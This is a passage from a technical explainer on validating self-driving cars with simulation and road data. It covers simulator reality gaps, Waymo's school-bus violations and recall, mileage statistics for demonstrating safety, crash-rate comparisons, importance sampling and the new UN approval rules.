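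When a simulator's results vary between runs, one run is not enough to judge a car. If a car runs a stop sign in 20% of repeats, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the failure, and ten runs still have an 11% chance of missing it. Repeats also help estimate how often the car fails in that scenario. But the estimate reflects the simulator's random variation, which comes from things like the order in which a computer finishes its calculations, rather than the real variation caused by tyres, weather and people.

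### Changing one part at a time

Fremont's team could list possible causes of the gap but not separate them. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did so by replacing the simulated parts of a test in stages. They used a small model car on indoor tracks, where it had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles, and matched the track layout and obstacles in four set-ups:

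| Set-up | What moves | What the car's sensors supply |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A simulated car | Simulated images |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The real car | Simulated images |
| Mixed reality | The real car | Real images with virtual obstacles added |
| Real test | The real car | Real images |

Switching to the real car made the motion more realistic, but differences in its camera images affected its behaviour more. Of the three artificial set-ups, only mixed reality reproduced the failures of the real tests. An equivalent sign test would insert a virtual stop sign into the camera images of a real car as it drives along an empty track. The tester could then change the sign between runs without putting up a new post.

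The result may not fully apply to road vehicles. A model car is light and slow, so errors in its simulated braking matter little. For a car approaching a stop line at 50 km/h, such errors could matter as much as errors in the images.

### Validating a simulator for a stated use

Nobody can validate a simulator for every possible test, because every model leaves something out. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, therefore use the term "sufficiently valid", which always means valid enough for a particular purpose. They give the example of choosing between two models of how a car moves. A single-track model treats the car like a bicycle, with one wheel at the front and one at the back. A double-track model has all four wheels and takes longer to run. The single-track model may be good enough for one test case but not for another.

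A single-track model may well be enough to simulate a car braking in a straight line towards a stop sign on a dry road. But it has no separate left and right wheels, so it could not have revealed the robot car's fault with a stop sign in the middle of a turn.

Steimle and colleagues propose a method for assigning each test case to a suitable rig. The method classifies each rig by the specific parts it uses for a test, including its sensor and vehicle models and their settings, because two rigs with the same broad label, such as "software-in-the-loop", can contain very different models. It then compares what the test case needs with what each combination of parts can do, to find the most efficient combination whose results would be sufficiently valid. Experts still have to make some of the judgements. According to the three engineers, experts usually check validity even less formally, by laying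 graphs of simulated and measured data side by side and deciding whether they look alike.

Wagner, Groh and colleagues, in *Towards Cross-Verification and Use of Simulation in the Assessment of Automated Driving*, set out a more exact check that starts from a real drive:

1. Record a drive, using reference equipment that measures each vehicle's position to within about a centimetre.
2. Convert the recording into a scenario.
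3. Simulate the scenario with the same driving software, letting it control the ego vehicle freely.
4. Compare the two drives, and trace any difference back to the step that caused it.

In one test, a car was driving itself at 100 km/h when another car cut in and braked. The real car braked and stayed in its lane, while the simulated car reacted about a second earlier and began to change lanes.

The real sensors had placed the other car 1.4 metres too far away. At 100 km/h, a car covers that distance in 0.05 seconds, so this error explains only a twentieth of the difference. The main cause was a delay in the real sensors' estimate of the other car's speed. In the simulation, the software received the speed without the delay and could detect immediately that the other car was braking. The simulation also underestimated the accident risk, which was more than ten times higher when calculated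 for the real drive.

A sensor delay of this kind could affect a test of yielding at a stop sign, where the ego vehicle has to judge the speed of crossing traffic. Making the other car's path more accurate would not fix this problem. This drive had both a position error and a sensor delay, so a faithful simulation has to include both. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* argues more generally that reducing one discrepancy does not show that simulated and physical tests reach the same verdict.

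Wagner and colleagues propose that once a simulation matches a recorded drive, it can be trusted for small variations on that drive. They generated 300 variations of the cut-in before they had added the sensor delay to the simulator, so the results show how the method would work but not how the real car would behave. They leave open how far a variation can depart from the recorded drive before the match no longer justifies trusting the simulation.

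For a stop sign, an engineer could measure whether the simulator is accurate enough. Suppose a real car approaches a stop line 20 times on a dry, level road at 20 to 50 km/h, and never stops more than 0.4 metres beyond the point where its simulated copy stops. The simulator is then reasonably good for deciding whether the car stops before the line under those conditions, provided that the simulated car stops at least 0.4 metres short of it. The engineer should check the simulator against runs that weren't used to tune it, since a model can fit its tuning runs and still be wrong about others.

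The measurements would not cover a wet road. If rain halves the grip, a car braking as hard as it can needs twice the distance, and a simulator that still uses the dry-road value would be wrong by far more than 0.4 metres. They would not cover sign recognition either, unless the real car had to find the sign with its own camera, or the duty to yield, unless there was crossing traffic. Each of those uses needs its own matched runs. (Regulators set their own requirements for the credibility of simulations, which a later section covers.)

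## Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

Fremont's team published both its simulated and track results, but when a commercial fleet breaks a traffic rule, outsiders usually see only what happened on the road. In the best-documented case, driverless cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo changed its software in November 2025, after tests it described only as "successful validation", but its cars kept passing stopped buses.

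### A stop sign that moves

When an American school bus stops for children, its driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign from the left side of the bus. A car's map can include ordinary stop signs, which stay in one place, but the car has to detect a bus's stop sign each time because the sign can appear anywhere along a street for a minute or so.

A school bus's stop sign also requires drivers to wait until the signals go off, whereas at an ordinary stop sign they can go once they have stopped and the way is clear. A car that stood still for three seconds and then drove past the bus could satisfy the German halting rule from the first section but would break the law. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for Austin's school district, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the Waymo cars treated the bus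 like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all.

In LawBreaker's notation, the core of the rule is:

G (bus signals on → ego vehicle does not pass the bus)

The precondition needs an exception for a car that is already beside the bus when the stop arm swings out, because that car cannot obey. It also has to specify which lanes the sign governs, and this varies by state. On an undivided road, traffic in both directions generally has to stop. Texas exempts oncoming drivers if a median or barrier separates the roadways, but New York requires them to stop even then. An oracle written for Texas would therefore pass some drives that are illegal in New York.

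### From the first inquiry to the recall query

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025 after a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the driverless car approached from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the left side past the stop arm. The bus probably hid the arm from the side street, but the car kept going after the arm came into view. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

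Austin's school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, so its records were unusually complete. The district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, in its 20 November letter to the company, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during school pick-up and drop-off hours. Waymo had already refused a similar request at a meeting that month, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

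Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. But Waymo installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras recorded the 19 violations in a period ending 14 November. Some or all of the five cars may therefore still have had the old software, which weakens these violations as evidence against the fix.

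On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It reported that every affected car had received the update by 17 November, so the recall required no further work.

By mid-January 2026, Austin's count had risen from 19 to 24. Had violations continued at 1.5 a week, there would have been about nine in the roughly six school weeks after the update, so the update may have helped. But even with no improvement, there would be about a 12% chance of five or fewer.

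On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether the fix was adequate and find out what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). "A majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified during its inquiry happened after 17 November 2025. A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix was defective.

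NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If the total includes Austin's first 19 violations, and most incidents came after the fix, then at least 20 did, many more than the five that the district had added to its count by mid-January. That still wouldn't show that the cars got worse, because the first 19 violations happened in about 13 weeks. Twenty violations over the roughly 35 school weeks after the fix would be about 0.6 a week, less than half the earlier rate.

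Waymo replied to the news of the query that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March". If this is true of Austin, where every bus has a camera, it is good evidence that something improved. At the old rate, there would have been about 30 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. With none, the zero-failure bound puts the upper limit on the weekly rate at about 3/20, or 0.15, a tenth of the old rate. This assumes that the cars met as many stopped buses as before and that the district was still issuing citations. It also doesn't show that the November fix worked, because Waymo may have changed the software, its remote staff's procedures or the cars' routes since then.

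### The causes on record

Waymo explained the problem in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature in its cars keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The feature caused no trouble around stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The recall update gives waiting for the bus priority over getting out of the way.

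Testing the new prediction method and the priority-vehicle feature separately might have missed the problem, just as testing signs one at a time would have missed the robot car's fault.

The explanation doesn't seem to cover all the incidents. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while Austin alone counted 19 violations by 14 November. Austin's count also starts on 19 August, about a month before the faulty release reached most of the fleet. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman points out that in many of the videos the car never visibly slowed down or stopped, whereas Waymo's filing describes cars that were stopping or had stopped and then set off again. Koopman speculates that a move towards end-to-end machine learning may be responsible.

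In at least one later case, a person gave the car a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with two lanes in each direction and a turn lane. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

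A simulation that gave the software the correct answer would have recorded a successful test. But the agent's mistake doesn't rule out a fault in the software, which needed help with a bus that had its red lights flashing in clear daylight. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote operators.

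Waymo reported no collisions from the fault. In January it said its performance had improved since the update and that it aimed to do better than human drivers around school buses. It also pointed to its overall crash record. Koopman replies that 24 violations among about 200 cars in Austin is equivalent to 12% of the fleet, while only about 1% of human drivers there break the rule.

That comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives much farther than a private car. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and roughly 2,000 vehicles imply 1,000 miles per vehicle each week, perhaps four times as far as an ordinary car. Adjusting for this would reduce the ratio from twelve to about three. A proper comparison would count violations per stopped bus encountered, and nobody has published that number for either group.

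Austin's police found that about 98% of the human drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. The district's assistant police chief told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning". A fine can make one driver more careful, but all the cars in a fleet with the same software can repeat an error until the company corrects it.

### What Waymo has disclosed about its tests

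Almost nothing is public about the tests behind the fix. The recall filing mentions "successful validation" but not whether Waymo used simulation, a test track or supervised driving, how many encounters with buses it tested, or what counted as a pass. Waymo decided on 30 October to release the update early and began installing it six days later, though its engineers may have started testing before that decision.

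On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for every relevant test and simulation, with its measures, pass criteria and findings (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*). It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and what criteria the car or a remote assistant could use to decide to pass one. Waymo's answers do not appear to be public. In a separate NHTSA inquiry into driving in school zones, the spaces for Waymo's answers to similar questions appear blank in the public copy.

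The only session on record took place in early December, after the update had reached all the cars. Hafezizadeh lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. Hafezizadeh describes the session as a test of the software. Waymo called it "data collection of various light patterns and conditions" in a statement to FOX 7 Austin for *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. If Waymo's description is accurate, the company was still collecting data on what bus signals look like several weeks after releasing the fix. Two or three more violations followed the session.

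Even a fairly large simulation could have missed a fault this rare. Suppose each of Austin's 200 Waymo cars met a stopped school bus twice per school day, or 2,000 encounters a week. Then 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of about one in 1,300 encounters. A random sample of 300 simulated encounters would contain no violations about 80% of the time, even if the simulator were perfect. Waymo would need to simulate about 4,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

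### How a fix can pass its tests and fail on the road

The tests may have lacked a scenario. If they only recreated the encounters that prompted Waymo's fix, in which a car waits for a bus and then sets off too early, the fix could have passed them all and still failed when a car came out of a side street, as in Atlanta, or when a bus turned on its signals just as the car arrived. STADA's method of listing arrangements could help find such omissions, if someone first wrote the school-bus rule for it.

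If the simulator gave the planner a finished description of the bus and its signals, the tests could not have revealed a perception error. Such an error could explain why the cars in some videos did not slow down. The question the car sent on 12 January also suggests that its software had trouble interpreting the signals.

The requirement itself may have been wrong. An oracle that checked only whether the car stopped for the bus would give a passing result to a car that stopped and then left too early, and one with the wrong rule about oncoming lanes would give a passing result to a car that never stopped. In the August fault, the requirement to wait for a school bus conflicted with the requirement to keep out of a bus's way, and the software sometimes gave priority to the wrong one.

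Finally, the fault may lie outside the software that Waymo tested, as with the remote agent's wrong answer. A later release could also have undone the fix, just as the August release broke something that had worked.

Investigators could separate these explanations by working through the records of each incident after 17 November 2025:

1. Check which software version the car was running. If the incidents began with a particular later release, that release is the main suspect.
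2. Check whether a remote assistant intervened, and compare the answer with the video.
3. Check what perception reported about the bus, its lights and its arm. If the signals were visible in the camera images but missing from the report, perception failed.
4. If perception was right, run the recorded scene in the simulator that Waymo used to validate the fix, with the same software version and oracle.

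The last step has three informative outcomes. If the simulated car passes the bus and the oracle accepts it, the requirement or the oracle is wrong. If the car passes the bus and the oracle reports a violation, the simulator can reproduce the fault, and the tests probably lacked a scenario like this one. If the simulated car waits where the real one drove on, the simulation differs from reality in a way that changes the car's behavior. An incident can have more than one cause, so investigators should keep looking even if they find that a remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

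NHTSA requested much of this evidence in December. It asked for the software version in each incident, the time of any request for remote help, and video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of what other road users would do. If those don't explain the car's decision, NHTSA also wants further views of the car's perception. These records would show more about the fix than the total number of incidents.

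### Ramp closures and rolling stops

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). There were at least 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones*, 2026). A ramp-closure sign is temporary, like a bus's stop arm, so a car's map may not show it. CBS News reports that the software failed to recognise the closures, but that doesn't establish whether the perception system missed the signs or the planner handled them wrongly.

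Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving while the fix was "under development". This removed the situation from their operational design domain, so safety did not depend on reliable tests of an unfinished fix. Koopman had urged Waymo to do the same with stopped school buses until it could prove it had solved the problem. School districts publish bus stops and estimated times, so Waymo could have avoided many of the encounters. Avoiding buses would have been more disruptive than avoiding freeways, because buses use ordinary streets at busy times, but it would have protected children from a fix that didn't fully work.

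Tesla's rolling-stop function, which the company disabled in a 2022 recall, had a different kind of fault, since Tesla's requirement conflicted with traffic law. More simulations testing the function against that requirement would only have produced more passes. An engineer could have found the fault without running any tests, by comparing the requirement with a state's definition of a stop.

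## How much real driving it takes to demonstrate safety

Waymo pointed to its overall crash record when its cars were found to have passed stopped school buses. Evidence from real driving doesn't depend on a simulator's accuracy. But serious crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before their absence is much evidence of safety.

### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, calculated how far that is. They started from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and applied the zero-failure bound with each mile as a trial. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this, a fleet has to drive

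*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Waymo is much faster. It had driven 170 million miles without a human driver by December 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. That is about 17 million a month, or 275 million in 16 months.

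If anyone dies, the fleet needs more miles. The same kind of calculation, using the Poisson distribution for counts of rare events, shows that it would need 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. According to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind in September 2025 as the car turned into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. That death counts even if the Waymo did nothing wrong, because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

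The mileage needed also depends heavily on the benchmark. RAND's figure counts people killed, while fleet studies usually count vehicles involved in crashes, so those studies count a fatal collision between two cars twice. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in four urban areas, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

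### Why an improvement takes longer to show

Suppose a fleet really has 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Over 275 million miles, that is a difference between 3.0 expected deaths and 2.4, which is far too small to detect. As the miles increase, the expected gap grows in proportion, but the random variation grows only with the square root:

| Miles driven | Deaths expected at the human rate | Deaths expected with 20% fewer | Gap | Typical random variation |
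|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 million | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 billion | 54 | 43 | 11 | 6.6 |
| 11.3 billion | 124 | 99 | 25 | 9.9 |

After 5 billion miles, the fleet has only a 50% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock calculate that raising the chance to 80% takes 11.3 billion miles. Waymo would need about 55 years to drive that far at its recent pace. Demonstrating a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

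A large improvement takes far fewer miles to show. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, 578 million miles would give it an 87% chance of a statistically significant result. Waymo could reach that distance around the end of 2027. The RAND report's well-known estimates of billions of miles apply to fleets only slightly safer than human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock consider their own figures optimistic, because they calculated them as if the rate for human drivers were known exactly. But police records miss many injuries and crashes, and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because of better vehicle design.

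### Old miles and new software

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says the inference requires "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A driverless fleet violates the first condition when it gets new software and the second when it enters a new city.

Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles without a death, installs a major update and drives another 20 million without one. If all the miles count, the fleet is close to RAND's target, but if only those since the update count, the upper limit on its death rate is 15 per 100 million miles, almost 14 times the human rate. Usually the old miles should count in part, since most updates leave most of the software's behaviour unchanged. But it is hard to know which behaviour has changed, as it was with the release that caused Waymo's school-bus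 fault.

Waymo replies that researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that recent miles make up most of its total because the fleet has grown so quickly. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's record so far. Waymo uses a separate review before deployment to decide whether a new release is safe, so its crash record can't replace simulation for that purpose.

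### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo compares its driverless crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts every crash in which another vehicle or person made contact with its car, whoever was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts, with the human benchmark treated as exact.

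| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The last row is the least certain, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify injuries as serious and leaves out cases where it could not get the report in time.

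The reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by crash type. At intersections, Waymo had 15 where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. For rear-end collisions, it had 88 instead of 169, a reduction of 48%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) notes that an earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, also found the largest reduction at intersections.

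In an independent check, Teoh and colleagues read the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They found 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, which is 0.32 times the human rate (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

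Results for some of the smaller groups are inconclusive. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, for a ratio of 1.19 with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. In Austin, its overall crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes there. Waymo's newer data covers more miles and largely resolves the uncertainty about cyclists, with nine injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65.

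### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark is the biggest source of uncertainty. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study's is 1.27. They differ partly because the IIHS study covered the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human figure because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

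Waymo's choices are reasonable, and it seems to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the size of the reduction depends on those choices. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries, and without the adjustment that number would be about 510. Waymo's latest injury-crash rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, would still be 47% below the human rate if compared with the much lower IIHS benchmark for the city.

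Police records can also make Waymo look worse. The IIHS study found that Waymo had 35% fewer crashes of all severities than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. Streetsblog's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may be responsible. The data supports this, since injury crashes make up 53% of human drivers' crashes in San Francisco but 29% in Phoenix, as would happen if San Francisco's police recorded fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than human drivers'.

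Another objection is that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes above a set severity, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes. This is a good reply, but empty cars still lower the injury count.

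Critics also object that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted people. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo says it is measuring its effect on current traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. That comparison accounts for the age of the cars but does not exclude drunk or distracted drivers.

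Waymo's record is enough to show that its fleet has had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the streets where it has operated. It is very probably enough to show the same for serious injuries, but not for deaths. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the 50 million miles in that study, so a fleet no safer than they are would have none a third of the time by luck. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six. The difference would be statistically significant if Waymo had been in one, but would narrowly miss significance if it had been in two. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it has too few miles to test for a difference.

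The record also does not cover other companies. Most do not publish their mileage, so their crash rates cannot be calculated. Jang gets around this by comparing types of crashes instead of rates. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle from behind about an eighth as often as they were hit. The ratio was similar with Waymo left out, but its uncertainty interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

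### Obeying signs and avoiding harm

A low crash rate is weak evidence that a car obeys signs, because many violations harm nobody. In its recall filing, Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, even though its cars had driven past buses while children were getting on or off.

Cars also crash while obeying the rules. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 24 of them, another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 mph to 6 mph. The limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. An oracle for the speed limit would have passed that drive, though a careful driver might have gone more slowly.

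The number of crashes that violations cause is the number of violations multiplied by the average chance that a violation leads to a crash. That chance is far higher when a car runs a stop sign in front of a lorry than when it runs one at an empty junction at night. So vehicles with the same crash record can differ greatly in how often they obey signs.

Waymo's 15 injury crashes at intersections amount to one per 18 million miles. Suppose, for illustration, that its cars meet one stop sign per mile and that all of those crashes happened because a Waymo ran a stop sign. If one violation in 1,000 causes an injury crash, the cars run one stop sign in 18,000. But if they run signs mostly when nobody is near, and only one violation in 100,000 causes an injury crash, the same crash rate would mean they run one in 180.

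There is little direct evidence on how violation rates relate to crash rates. For human drivers, Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes, but they caution that it didn't necessarily cause them. Calculating a risk per mile would also require knowing how many miles people drive drunk. In simulation, LawBreaker's runs with both a violation and an accident don't establish that one caused the other, and TrafficSignBench compared too few distinct planners to give a reliable correlation. A useful study of driverless fleets would need counts of signs encountered, violations and crashes for the same cars, but companies don't publish the first two.

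Even a fleet with an excellent crash record therefore needs a test of sign compliance. This test takes far less driving than a test of the death rate, because violations are much more common than deaths. About 3,000 sign encounters without a violation are enough to support a limit of one violation per 1,000 encounters.

### Simulating rare events more often

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so importance sampling makes dangerous events common in the simulation, then gives each resulting crash a smaller weight to correct for how rare the event is on the road. Unlike the searches for violations described earlier, this method can estimate a failure rate.

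Suppose a cyclist rides out from behind a parked van at one stop sign in 10,000. The car hits the cyclist in 10% of these cases and never crashes otherwise, so its true crash rate is 10 per million approaches. The method works like this:

1. Include the hidden cyclist in half of 2,000 simulated approaches.
2. Count the crashes. There should be about 100.
3. Weight each crash by the event's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002.
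4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of runs: 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.00001, or 10 per million.

The estimate is accurate to within about 20% at 95% confidence. Ordinary random simulation would need roughly 10 million runs for the same precision.

The frequency of hidden cyclists still has to be measured in real driving. Measuring it to within 20% takes about 96 sightings, or 960,000 approaches, whereas measuring the crash rate directly would take 96 crashes and 9.6 million approaches. Ordinary cars with cameras can collect the sightings without putting an unproven driverless car in traffic. The measured frequency also remains usable when the software changes, as long as the new software doesn't alter how often the car gets into that situation. The developer can then rerun 2,000 simulations for each release instead of starting the mileage count again, which is the best argument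 for using simulation to shorten road testing.

Real traffic has too many possible events for an engineer to choose the dangerous ones by hand. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023) describes a neural network trained to choose when the surrounding vehicles make a dangerous manoeuvre. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments from records of normal driving, so that the network learned from the few that mattered. They tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with virtual traffic around it. Their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic. If that gain applied to RAND's 11.3 billion miles, between 113,000 and 11.3 million miles would be enough.

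Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the rarity of dangerous events makes driving software harder to train as well as to test.

Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the sample contains only crashes that people had. It can't reveal new kinds of crashes that the software would cause, for example by stopping where a human driver would not.

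### Errors that reweighting cannot remove

The weights correct for the tester's decision to simulate an event more often. They do not correct for a wrong belief about how common it is, or for a simulated car that behaves differently from the real one. In the stop-sign example, the 2,000 runs would usually give the same answer in all of these cases:

| What is wrong | True crashes per million approaches | Estimate |
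|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden cyclists are five times as common as assumed | 50 | 10 |
| The real car hits 30% of hidden cyclists, not 10% | 30 | 10 |
| The car also crashes in one ordinary approach in 50,000 | 30 | Usually 10 |

The calculated error would still be about 20% each time, because it measures only the random variation between runs. More runs would reduce the calculated error, but the answer would still be wrong.

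The problem in the last row is the choice of events. Only 1,000 of the runs are ordinary approaches, so there is a 98% chance that none of them contains the extra kind of crash. If one did, it would have a weight of almost 2, ten thousand times that of a crash with a cyclist, and would raise the estimate from 10 per million to about 1,010. A tester who sees such a jump knows that the sampling has missed something important, but the absence of a jump doesn't rule that out. If the simulator contains no faded signs, reweighting can't add the crashes they cause.

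*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan et al., 2023) addresses the first error by training simulated traffic to reproduce the rates of crashes and near misses in real traffic. This makes the assumed frequencies more believable, at least for places like those in the data. The car's own braking and perception still need matched track tests like those described earlier.

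A developer with a large fleet can also check the whole method against crashes that happen often enough to measure their rate. If the simulation predicts about 180 injury crashes over 271 million miles, and Waymo's cars had 183, the match supports the simulation's estimate for injuries. The simulation could still be wrong about deaths, which may come from rarer events and higher speeds.

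## What approval rules accept as evidence from simulation

An authority approving a driverless car before it goes on sale has no fleet record to compare with the simulation, and test driving alone cannot provide one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) suggests a safety target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that a car meets this target would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. Approval rules therefore have to accept other evidence, including simulation.

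### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum where governments agree on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules are in two texts because countries have joined two agreements. Regulation No. 185 is for the parties to a 1958 agreement, who recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for the parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, and it binds manufacturers only in countries that have written it into their own law.

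Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The document that explains how to apply both texts is still a draft. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects UN vehicle documents.

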